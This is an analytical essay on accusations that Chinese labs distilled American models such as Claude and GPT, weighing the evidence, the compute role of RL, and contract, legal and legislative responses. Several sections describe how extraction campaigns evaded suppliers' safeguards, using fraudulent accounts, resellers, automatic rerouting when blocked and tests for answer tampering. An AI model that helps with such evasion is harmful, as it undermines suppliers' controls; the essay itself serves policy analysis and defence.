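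Anthropic has long supported export controls, and this claim is important to its argument for them. People have taken the success of Chinese labs as a sign that limits on chip sales don't work. Anthropic replies that the labs succeeded partly by copying, and that copying at scale requires advanced chips. The second point is only half right, because the supplier's chips generate the answers. The student's developer needs large numbers of its own chips mainly for pre-training and RL, which it would have to do even without a teacher.

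### The White House memo and the case against Alibaba

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation government policy in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios noted that the charge could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

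Kratsios promised that the government would share information about such campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The government was also considering ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Qian, an analyst, told the association that beliefs about these campaigns were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That was a fair description in April, when the most detailed public evidence came from companies that compete with the accused firms.

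In June, Anthropic made the largest accusation by number of exchanges, against operators affiliated with Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That was many more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three firms combined, and the operators sent these requests after Anthropic had announced stronger defences. The requests concentrated on reasoning by agents, software engineering and long tasks.

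The accounts averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but that is only 26 per account, no more than a busy customer might send. The accusation therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's reasons for linking these accounts to one another and to Alibaba. "Alibaba-affiliated" is less specific than Anthropic's description in February, when it traced requests to particular members of staff. It might mean the team that trains Qwen, another part of Alibaba, or a contractor.

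SCSP calls these numbers allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified, and warns that the figures for different firms cover different periods. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges is slightly lower than the 45.35 million its four company figures add up to, because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. SCSP also notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about supplying chips. That denial isn't evidence for or against distillation.

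### The September advisory

The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026 from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accuse six named firms of taking billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges.

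| Firm, with the models it was training | Period | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, Kimi K3) | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, including GPT-4o for K2 and Claude Fable 5 for K3 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
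| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies also advise American companies to look for suspicious usage, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

The accusation carries some added weight because three security agencies signed it, and they can draw on intelligence that companies don't have. The lists include Google's and xAI's models, so the agencies apparently relied on more than the public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic had been passing its indicators to the authorities since at least February, and Kratsios had promised to pass information back to the companies. Some of the agencies' evidence may therefore have come from the companies, in which case the advisory partly repeats the earlier accusations. The advisory also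 doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure for Alibaba, because its entry on that firm covers late 2025, not April to June 2026.

The agencies make a much stronger claim about capability than their evidence supports. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The scale of a campaign shows how much a firm wanted the data, but not how much the data improved its models or how they would have performed without it. The agencies' own entry on MiniMax also describes the firm using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software work. That would break Anthropic's rules and might well make MiniMax's engineers faster, but any resulting gains wouldn't come from distillation.

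They also call DeepSeek's best-known number misleading. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, which the agencies say leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure covers only the final training run, so it leaves out a lot, but the price of a teacher model's answers would be a small part of what is missing. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2% of the reported amount. The sum could be far larger if the agencies mean that DeepSeek avoided the expense of developing such a teacher itself, but that depends on how much V3 learned from it.

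The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this alleges awareness, not direction. That is a weaker charge than Axios's April description of the accused as "China-backed".

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. In the reported remarks, he spoke about the Americans' motives and didn't address any particular firm or model. None of the six firms responded to requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a firm facing possible sanctions would have reason to say nothing even if the charge were false.

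### The dates in the case against DeepSeek

The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". This can't be right as written, because R1 came out in January 2025 and the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies might mean later versions. The table shows the dates of those updates, taken from DeepSeek's *Change Log*, beside the release dates of some of the American models on the agencies' list.

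| Date | DeepSeek release | American model on the list |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | |
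| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

Later versions of R1 don't solve the problem. The last one in the log is R1-0528, from May 2025, which DeepSeek replaced in August with V3.1, a single model that can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. No version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4 is barely possible, since it came out six days before R1-0528.

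Later versions of V3 better explain why the sentence names V3, but only if the agencies' dates are wrong. DeepSeek had two weeks to use GPT-5's outputs in V3.1, which would have been very quick, and more than six weeks to use them in V3.1-Terminus. It had two months to use Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs in V3.2, but V3.2 came out in December 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 itself came out too late for a campaign that ended in "mid-2025".

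The most charitable reading is that the agencies combined a campaign that began in late 2024 with a list of every American model that DeepSeek had used by late 2025. The claim about access could then be accurate, and the mistake would be matching the American models to the wrong DeepSeek ones. The mistake is still serious because R1 led many people to ask whether distillation had made training compute a poor guide to capability.

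At least nine of the twelve American models on the list didn't exist when the original R1 came out, so DeepSeek couldn't have used them to train it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly did exist. DeepSeek may well have used them for general answers, but GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics, so it is very unlikely to have taught R1 to reason. The obvious candidate for that was o1, which isn't on the list. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of targeting reasoning in general, but they don't name mathematics among the skills they say it took. The skills they do name include legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as an assistant.

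Other entries contain smaller errors. OpenAI never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", so the agencies presumably mean small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The list for Moonshot includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without an OpenAI account. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. A later update to M2 could explain this discrepancy.

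Outsiders can check the dates, and the ones for R1 are wrong. This doesn't show that the firms didn't query these models, and the agencies may have good evidence that they did, but outsiders can't examine it.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In late October 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. A Reuters summary, published in Deccan Chronicle as *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), identifies these models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek launched on 17 October. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the firms did this after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, which suggests that they may have switched to OpenAI's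 model when Anthropic's became harder to use.

DeepSeek can update a model quickly enough to make this possible. When it upgraded V4-Flash in July 2026, it kept the same architecture and size and repeated only the training that comes after pre-training. It reported results far above those of an early version of its larger V4-Pro. A firm that works this way could train a released model on a new teacher's answers without another large pre-training run.

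The Information attributes its report to unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and Reuters doesn't say where they worked, so readers can't judge their motives. If they worked at OpenAI, they would know about the requests but have the same limited view of the training as any other supplier. People inside DeepSeek or Moonshot could know what the firms did with the answers, and their claim that the new models "relied heavily" on Astra would be better evidence about capability than anything a supplier can see from its own servers.

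## How much the accused firms' models owe to distillation

The US security agencies that accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 call distillation the "critical core" of how those firms develop models. If so, the firms can get near the frontier only while they have a stronger model to learn from. Three writers think distillation is useful but oversold: Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3; Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra; and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected. If they are right, most of the accused firms would get near the frontier without it, somewhat later.

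### The case that distillation is central

The firms' alleged behaviour is stronger evidence for the agencies' view than the scale of the campaigns. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk, switched routes automatically when a supplier blocked them, and tested the answers for tampering by the supplier. The tests suggest that the firms trained on the answers and cared how well the training worked, because a firm that only wanted to compare Claude with its own model would have much less reason to run them.

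Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on reasoning text that the firms extracted from Claude by working around its normal settings. Claude's answers on the web might have the same effect, but Lambert still attributes it to distillation despite being generally skeptical of the agencies' view.

A large benefit from distillation is plausible, because in controlled experiments a 32B model learned far more mathematics from R1's traces than from RL alone. A firm that could get a similar gain in programming or office work would have a strong reason to put this much effort into distillation.

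Xu and Millidge explain why Chinese firms in particular might want to train on stronger models' outputs. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have doctors, programmers and other experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge calls this distilling from humans, and says that Chinese labs (and Zyphra) prefer to distill from models because it is far cheaper for similar quality. Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, writes in Interconnected that China has no comparable data industry. One researcher there told him that his team had tried local suppliers and found their work too poor to use.

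On this account, a teacher model mostly replaces paid experts. It saves a firm money and time, but the firm may need almost as many chips as before.

Xu also thinks only independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have this need, because labs inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team, can use data from the rest of the business. When he wrote, Anthropic had publicly accused only those three labs. Anthropic later attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to all three together, which doesn't fit his explanation well. Either the Qwen team wanted Claude's answers despite having Alibaba's data, or Anthropic was wrong about who sent the requests.

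### How much text the firms may have collected

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so outsiders have to guess how much text the firms obtained. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges come to about 16.4 million, which gives:

16.4 million × 10,000 ≈ 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 ≈ 410 billion tokens

He rounds this to 150–400 billion. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, it would cost $1.5 million to $4 million.

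For comparison, the Kimi Team (2025) say that Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The table lists these amounts beside the sizes of other models' fine-tuning sets.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 4.7 million |
| DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude, on Lambert's assumption | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | 4.3 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
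| Moonshot's and MiniMax's alleged exchanges, on Lambert's assumption | 150–400 billion |
| Kimi K2's pre-training text | 15.5 trillion |

Moonshot and MiniMax may therefore have collected 7.5 to 20 times as much text as the Olmo 3 team used for fine-tuning. Lambert thinks a tenfold increase on Olmo's set would be reasonable and that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. The collected text would still be only 1–3% of the amount used to pre-train K2.

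The number of tokens per exchange is the least certain part of the estimate. Lambert's lower figure is realistic for a full reasoning trace, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples average about 9,000 tokens. But Anthropic says MiniMax's requests focused on agentic coding. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task at every step, including files and error messages, and the model may reply with a single short command. If Claude wrote an average of only 1,500 tokens per exchange, the two firms got about 25 billion tokens of its text, not much more than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Epoch AI suggests MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens, which works out at just under 8,000 per exchange.

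More text also doesn't guarantee a better student model. Olmo 3 got worse when its developers fine-tuned it on additional traces from Qwen3-32B. Lambert says the research community has seen many such cases, and that finding which outputs help is a research problem in itself. He expects Chinese labs to be especially good at this out of necessity.

Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and thinks they were probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. He is probably right that they had little effect, but their quantity alone doesn't show it. On his own assumption, the exchanges contain at least a third as much text as R1's whole fine-tuning set, and s1 improved a great deal with a thousandth of that. A large effect is unlikely because DeepSeek was asking Claude to grade answers and reword political questions as well as to reason, and by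 then its own models could already write good reasoning traces.

### Why a firm still has to do its own RL

Lambert and Millidge both base their arguments mainly on reinforcement learning (RL). They say that a teacher model's text is useful before RL, but that most of the improvement in recent models comes from RL itself, and a firm can't get that improvement by buying text.

DeepSeek's RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why. The student answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets a score. Training then compares each score with the others:

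Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and Aᵢ sets how strongly training pushes the student toward or away from that answer. Suppose the student gets two answers right out of eight. Aᵢ is then about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one, so the student becomes more likely to do what it did in the two right answers.

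This works because the student wrote all eight answers, so comparing them shows which of its habits lead to success and which lead to mistakes. A teacher's answer contains steps the student would rarely have taken, so it shows little about the student's own mistakes. A developer can still train the student to copy the teacher's answer, but that is fine-tuning again and has the same limits.

RL takes a lot of computing power because the student writes so many answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. But the student writes one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently, so generation usually takes most of the chip time. RL therefore accounts for a larger share of the chips a firm needs than of the operations counted for legal purposes.

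The larger the share of compute that goes to RL, the less compute a teacher can save. The RL that taught R1 to reason took about 15% of its total compute. If a teacher cut all the other training to a quarter and left the RL unchanged, the total would fall 2.8-fold. If RL took half the compute, the same cut would reduce the total only 1.6-fold. Lambert says RL now accounts for a much larger part of models' final performance than it used to, so he expects distillation to keep losing importance.

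### How a teacher can help with RL

The agencies' defenders can fairly reply that a teacher can help RL without writing the student's attempts. It can teach the student the basics of a new skill, write practice problems and grade the student's answers. All three can be valuable, but they save very different amounts of compute.

A first grasp of a skill matters because a student trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. If all eight scores are zero, none is better than the average. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Finding one success takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and finding one for each of 1,000 problems takes about 7 × 10²¹. A teacher could supply 1,000 worked solutions for about $100.

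That saves a huge amount of compute on this step, but 7 × 10²¹ is only about 1% of the compute used to train R1 to reason, so the firm could do without the teacher. If the success rate were one in a million, the search would take more compute than all of R1's reasoning training, and without a teacher the firm might give up on the skill. Lambert's example of where this might happen is CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems on which American labs are far ahead.

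Millidge thinks the problem seldom arises. A developer can have the model make many attempts, fine-tune it on the best ones and repeat, which wastes some compute but works. DeepSeek's RL on the V3 base model needed no starting examples, but that model could already solve some AIME problems, so correct answers were not extremely rare. Millidge says the usual difficulties are getting varied tasks, scoring them reliably and stopping the model from cheating.

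A teacher can help with those tasks too. Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of fine-tuning, especially when each one needs a simulated working environment for later RL. A strong model that writes and tests such environments could save months of engineering. The student still has to attempt every task, so the teacher saves compute only by helping to avoid bad ones. If half of a firm's tasks were too easy or too hard for the student to learn from, replacing them would at best halve the compute needed for RL.

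Buying grades from a stronger model saves less computation. For mathematics and most programming, a simple program can check the answer with almost no computation. Written work needs a model as judge, and a judge the same size as the student uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. Writing the attempt and training the student on it take another eight, so buying the grades would reduce the total by a fifth at most. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would also be too few for this to be practical. If a run involved 10 million attempts, they could grade 1.5% of them.

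Lambert adds that graders in RL are messy and that no Chinese lab could afford to use a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 as one. He thinks DeepSeek more likely used Claude's grades to start training its own judge, or for a small experiment. Training a judge takes far fewer grades than running RL, so even a small number of exchanges might have helped.

### What the firms disclose about their training

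*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that for tasks with no simple check, the company writes scoring criteria and has the model being trained grade the attempts. RL improves the model's grading along with its answers, and DeepSeek says this takes only a small number of human annotations. DeepSeek therefore didn't need Claude as a grader during V4's RL. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade against set criteria, so Claude's verdicts could have helped get the model's own grading working.

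The rest of V4's later training relies on DeepSeek's own specialist models, each fine-tuned and then trained with RL. DeepSeek distilled more than ten of them into one student, a step that replaced a final stage of mixed RL. Distillation is therefore central to how DeepSeek now finishes a model, but this kind needs the teachers' full output probabilities, which customers of Claude or GPT can't get. DeepSeek mentions the specialists' initial fine-tuning but doesn't say where the examples came from, and an American model would be most useful at that step.

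Pre-training is better documented. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and read 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost three times V3's total, and close enough to the European threshold that later training may well have pushed the model's total past it. A firm that relied mainly on copying would have had less reason to triple its pre-training.

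V4's smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, but its base model beat the previous base model, which has 37 billion, on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek lists. This improvement came before any fine-tuning on example answers. DeepSeek attributes it to better architecture, data and training methods. The better data might include text from stronger models, and DeepSeek added recordings of agents at work late in pre-training. But it says it filtered mass-produced machine text out of its web pages, which would have reduced accidental distillation somewhat.

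Moonshot's reports describe a similar mixture. The Kimi Team trained K2 with a large pipeline for synthesising examples of agents at work, followed by RL in real and simulated environments. Such a pipeline could use Moonshot's own models or somebody else's. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that K2's successor was trained on text and images together in pre-training and RL, but that its "zero-vision" fine-tuning used examples without images. Fine-tuning therefore left little room for the computer-vision answers that Anthropic says Moonshot sought from Claude, though Moonshot could have used them elsewhere or in a later model.

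K3, released in July 2026, was trained in much the same sequence as DeepSeek-V4. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, Moonshot fine-tuned the model, used RL to make nine specialists for different subjects and levels of effort, and then distilled them into one model.

K3 is also much larger than K2. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) reports that K3 activates 104 billion parameters per token, compared with K2's 32 billion. If Moonshot trained both on the same amount of text, K3's pre-training took 3.25 times as much compute. Moonshot also says on its product site (Kimi, 2026) that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Together these would be worth an eightfold increase in compute, which might explain most of K3's improvement without any distillation. But Moonshot's 2.5 figure includes gains from "refined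 training and data recipes", which could involve text from Claude.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for K3 as well as distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. If the accusation about chips is true, it weakens the argument that distillation was the core of K3's development. A compute-based count would also be less likely to miss a model trained on many advanced chips, provided that somebody knew about the chips.

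MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they didn't get most of what they needed from Claude's answers. But some of those experiments may have been on how best to use a teacher model's text.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The speed at which Chinese models have caught up might indicate how much distillation has helped them. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. SCSP read approximate scores off Epoch's chart and found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023. R1 cut the lead to about 3 points in January 2025, scoring roughly 139 to the American model's 142. By November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158,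 a lead of 5.

These figures don't closely match the timing of the alleged campaigns. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the campaigns can account for only the last part of the fall from 26 points to 3. The gap then tripled during 2025, when the agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all collecting outputs. Distillation may still have helped, since the gap might have grown to 15 points without it, or American labs might have improved unusually fast.

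The gap can't separate these possibilities because it compares only the leading model on each side. Its size depends on the compute, algorithms and data behind both models, and even on which company released a model that month. To isolate the effect of distillation, somebody would have to train the same Chinese model again without the teacher's text. SCSP itself says that benchmark data can't distinguish distillation from Chinese engineering, and it accepts that some of the engineering gains are real.

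Epoch AI weakly guesses that the ratio between American and Chinese computing budgets didn't change much up to early 2026, which would be a simpler explanation for why the capability gap didn't either. Chinese labs can also copy ideas without copying outputs. After OpenAI released o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute, although OpenAI kept o1's reasoning secret. They had learned that the approach worked and could look for their own way to do it. Benchmark scores would show the same rapid catching up whether labs copied ideas or outputs.

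The scores may also make the models look closer than they are. Lambert says Chinese labs put more effort into benchmarks because they need the recognition, and Moonshot admits that K3 still has a "noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The small gap in scores isn't unique to Epoch's method, since Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave K3 57.1 and Fable 5 59.9 on its own index.

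Cutting off the accused firms' access to American models would test their reliance on distillation better than the index does. If distillation is the core of their development, they should fall well behind. Xu predicts a temporary setback for the labs that had come to rely on American outputs, while Millidge thinks Chinese progress wouldn't suffer much. The test would work only if a firm that lost one supplier couldn't switch to another.

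### Whether Claude Fable 5 could have taught Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied the next day that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other AI researchers complained that the government had given no evidence.

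Moonshot couldn't have pre-trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks, as Xian says, but a teacher's text is used mainly for fine-tuning, which is much quicker. Fine-tuning K3 on two passes through a dataset the size of R1's would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could do that in under four hours.

Moonshot would have had difficulty using Fable 5's answers in time because it fine-tunes before training nine specialists with RL and then merging them. To use the answers at the usual fine-tuning stage, it would have had to collect and filter them, then repeat all the RL and merging within 14 days. It could instead have briefly fine-tuned the finished model on them, but that risks undoing some of what RL had taught it, and the benefit would probably have been small. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no effect on K3 or on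 Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

Moonshot may have had access to Fable for longer than two weeks. Xu's essay, written almost four months after Anthropic's February accusations, discusses restrictions on Fable's release, so some customers may have had the model before 1 July. If Moonshot got access through one of them, Xian's dates don't establish how long it had. In September the agencies repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. They date Moonshot's whole campaign from mid-2025 but don't say when it began using Fable 5.

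Moonshot had some access to Fable 5's outputs by the time of the launch. Its launch post includes results from its own tests of Fable 5 on long programming tasks, and says that a third party ran Fable 5 for another comparison. Requests for such tests could look like distillation to a supplier, particularly if they came through disguised accounts. The tests could also produce transcripts of Fable 5's work that Moonshot might later train on.

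OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than the White House. He called K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

Moonshot may still have learned from older models, since the objection about dates applies only to Fable 5. The agencies also list Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which had been available for months. But K3 scores higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than both, and a model trained on one teacher's outputs wouldn't normally surpass that teacher. Moonshot might have combined the best skills of several models, as the agencies allege, but K3's performance probably also owes a good deal to its size and Moonshot's own RL.

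## Contract bans and technical defences

A firm can distill a closed model only if it gets enough of that model's outputs, so suppliers try to control who gets them and what they contain. Their terms of service forbid training on outputs. They also close accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and hide or change parts of what their models write. Members of Congress have also proposed punishing foreign firms that evade these measures.

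### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all barred customers from using their models to build competing ones. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited using outputs to develop models that compete with its own, and Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited developing models that compete with that service. Anthropic's commercial terms were broader, prohibiting customers from building any competing product or service, including training a competing model. xAI had a similar ban. The word "compete" is ambiguous. A company selling a general chatbot obviously competes with OpenAI, but a university that gives away a small research model may not.

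These terms bind only the customer who accepts them. If that customer publishes the answers, someone who downloads them has usually not agreed to the terms. Gudibande and colleagues trained their 2023 students on ChatGPT conversations that other people had put online, and DeepSeek trained its base model on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI might have a claim against the people who posted the text, but it has no contract with those who found it. A firm that pays someone else to collect outputs is in a weaker legal position than one that finds them online, because American courts generally allow a suit against anyone who knowingly induces a breach of contract.

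The Chinese firms accused of using resellers may or may not have accepted the terms, depending on who held the accounts. Employees who opened accounts under false names accepted the terms when they signed up. If a reseller held the accounts, the reseller accepted them and the firm may not have.

Even a claim against a customer clearly bound by the contract would be hard to win. The supplier would have to prove that the customer trained on the answers, and that training happens on the customer's own computers. To recover much money, the supplier would also have to show what it lost, and nobody has good evidence of how much the accused firms' models gained. A court might also refuse to enforce the clause. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, partly because X was using its terms to control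 copying that copyright law gives X no right to control. An AI company has a better argument because its customers open accounts to get the text, but it could face the same objection.

Suppliers have mostly enforced the ban by closing accounts. Anthropic's response, announced in February 2026, was better detection, stricter checks on new accounts, information sharing and technical countermeasures. Anthropic did not mention a lawsuit. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that month that no supplier had taken action against any of the smaller model builders. He recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry died down during 2024.

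### Whether other laws fill the gap

Copyright applies even to people who never accepted the terms, but in the United States it does not protect text written entirely by a model. It requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. OpenAI's terms also gave the customer whatever rights OpenAI had in the output. A rival that trains on Claude's answers is therefore probably not infringing Anthropic's copyright, however many it copies.

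Two other American laws are more promising, though Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, expects both to be inadequate against coordinated extraction backed by a foreign state. The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't cover people who misuse information they were allowed to obtain. That ruling probably protects a paying customer who trains on the answers, but probably not a firm that opens new accounts under false names after the supplier has banned it.

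The second is the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer that any customer can buy is hardly a secret, and the Act expressly permits reverse engineering. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover the use of false accounts. Reasoning traces are also more plausible secrets than answers, at least for suppliers that make an effort to hide them.

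A judgment under either law would still have little effect on a company with no American assets, the kind suppliers complain about most, because the supplier would have to persuade a foreign court to enforce it.

AI companies have another reason to be careful about suing distillers. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. A lab could consistently defend its own training while suing a distiller, because the distiller had agreed to a contract and most authors had no contract with the lab, but making both arguments in public would be awkward.

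### Bills and executive measures

The most developed proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which two Republicans introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities, without the owner's authorisation, to build or improve another model. The querying must also bypass the owner's access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, or from their concentration on particular skills.

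The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out such attacks. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that it would also create a public list of them and authorise sanctions. The same assessment would cover foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to barred customers, which partly addresses the problem of resellers. But the definition of an attack depends on querying the model, so it doesn't seem to cover a firm that trains on outputs someone else has published.

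The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an opinion piece in a student magazine. Four senators from both parties introduced a counterpart on 5 August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026). Its official purpose is almost the same as the House bill's, and its last recorded step was referral to the Banking Committee that day, according to the listing for the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026).

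The White House could act without either bill. In its April memo on Chinese distillation, it promised to look at ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but the think tank IAPS, in *AI Distillation Attacks*, asked the White House to specify which legal powers it meant to use. IAPS suggested the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to the foreign organisations on it, and a 2022 intellectual property law that allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets. Using the 2022 law would raise the same question as a lawsuit, which is whether a model's outputs are trade secrets.

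Other proposals would help suppliers defend themselves. On 13 July Senators Schiff and Banks filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would let AI companies share information about security risks without breaking antitrust law. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the amendment counts systematic querying designed to distill a model as "unauthorized access". This wouldn't make such querying a crime, because the definition applies only to the antitrust exemption. The exemption also doesn't cover boycotts, so two suppliers could share information about a suspicious customer but might not be able to agree to refuse it service. The Senate left the amendment available for later debate. Ten days after filing it, the two senators introduced a separate bill with the same aim, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

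The newest of these bills, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, told Johnson that rivals could stay six to 12 months behind American companies for "5 to 10% of the spend". That would mean spending 10 to 20 times less, a larger saving than Epoch AI's rough guess, which covers only the compute used to train one model.

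### The objection from ordinary research
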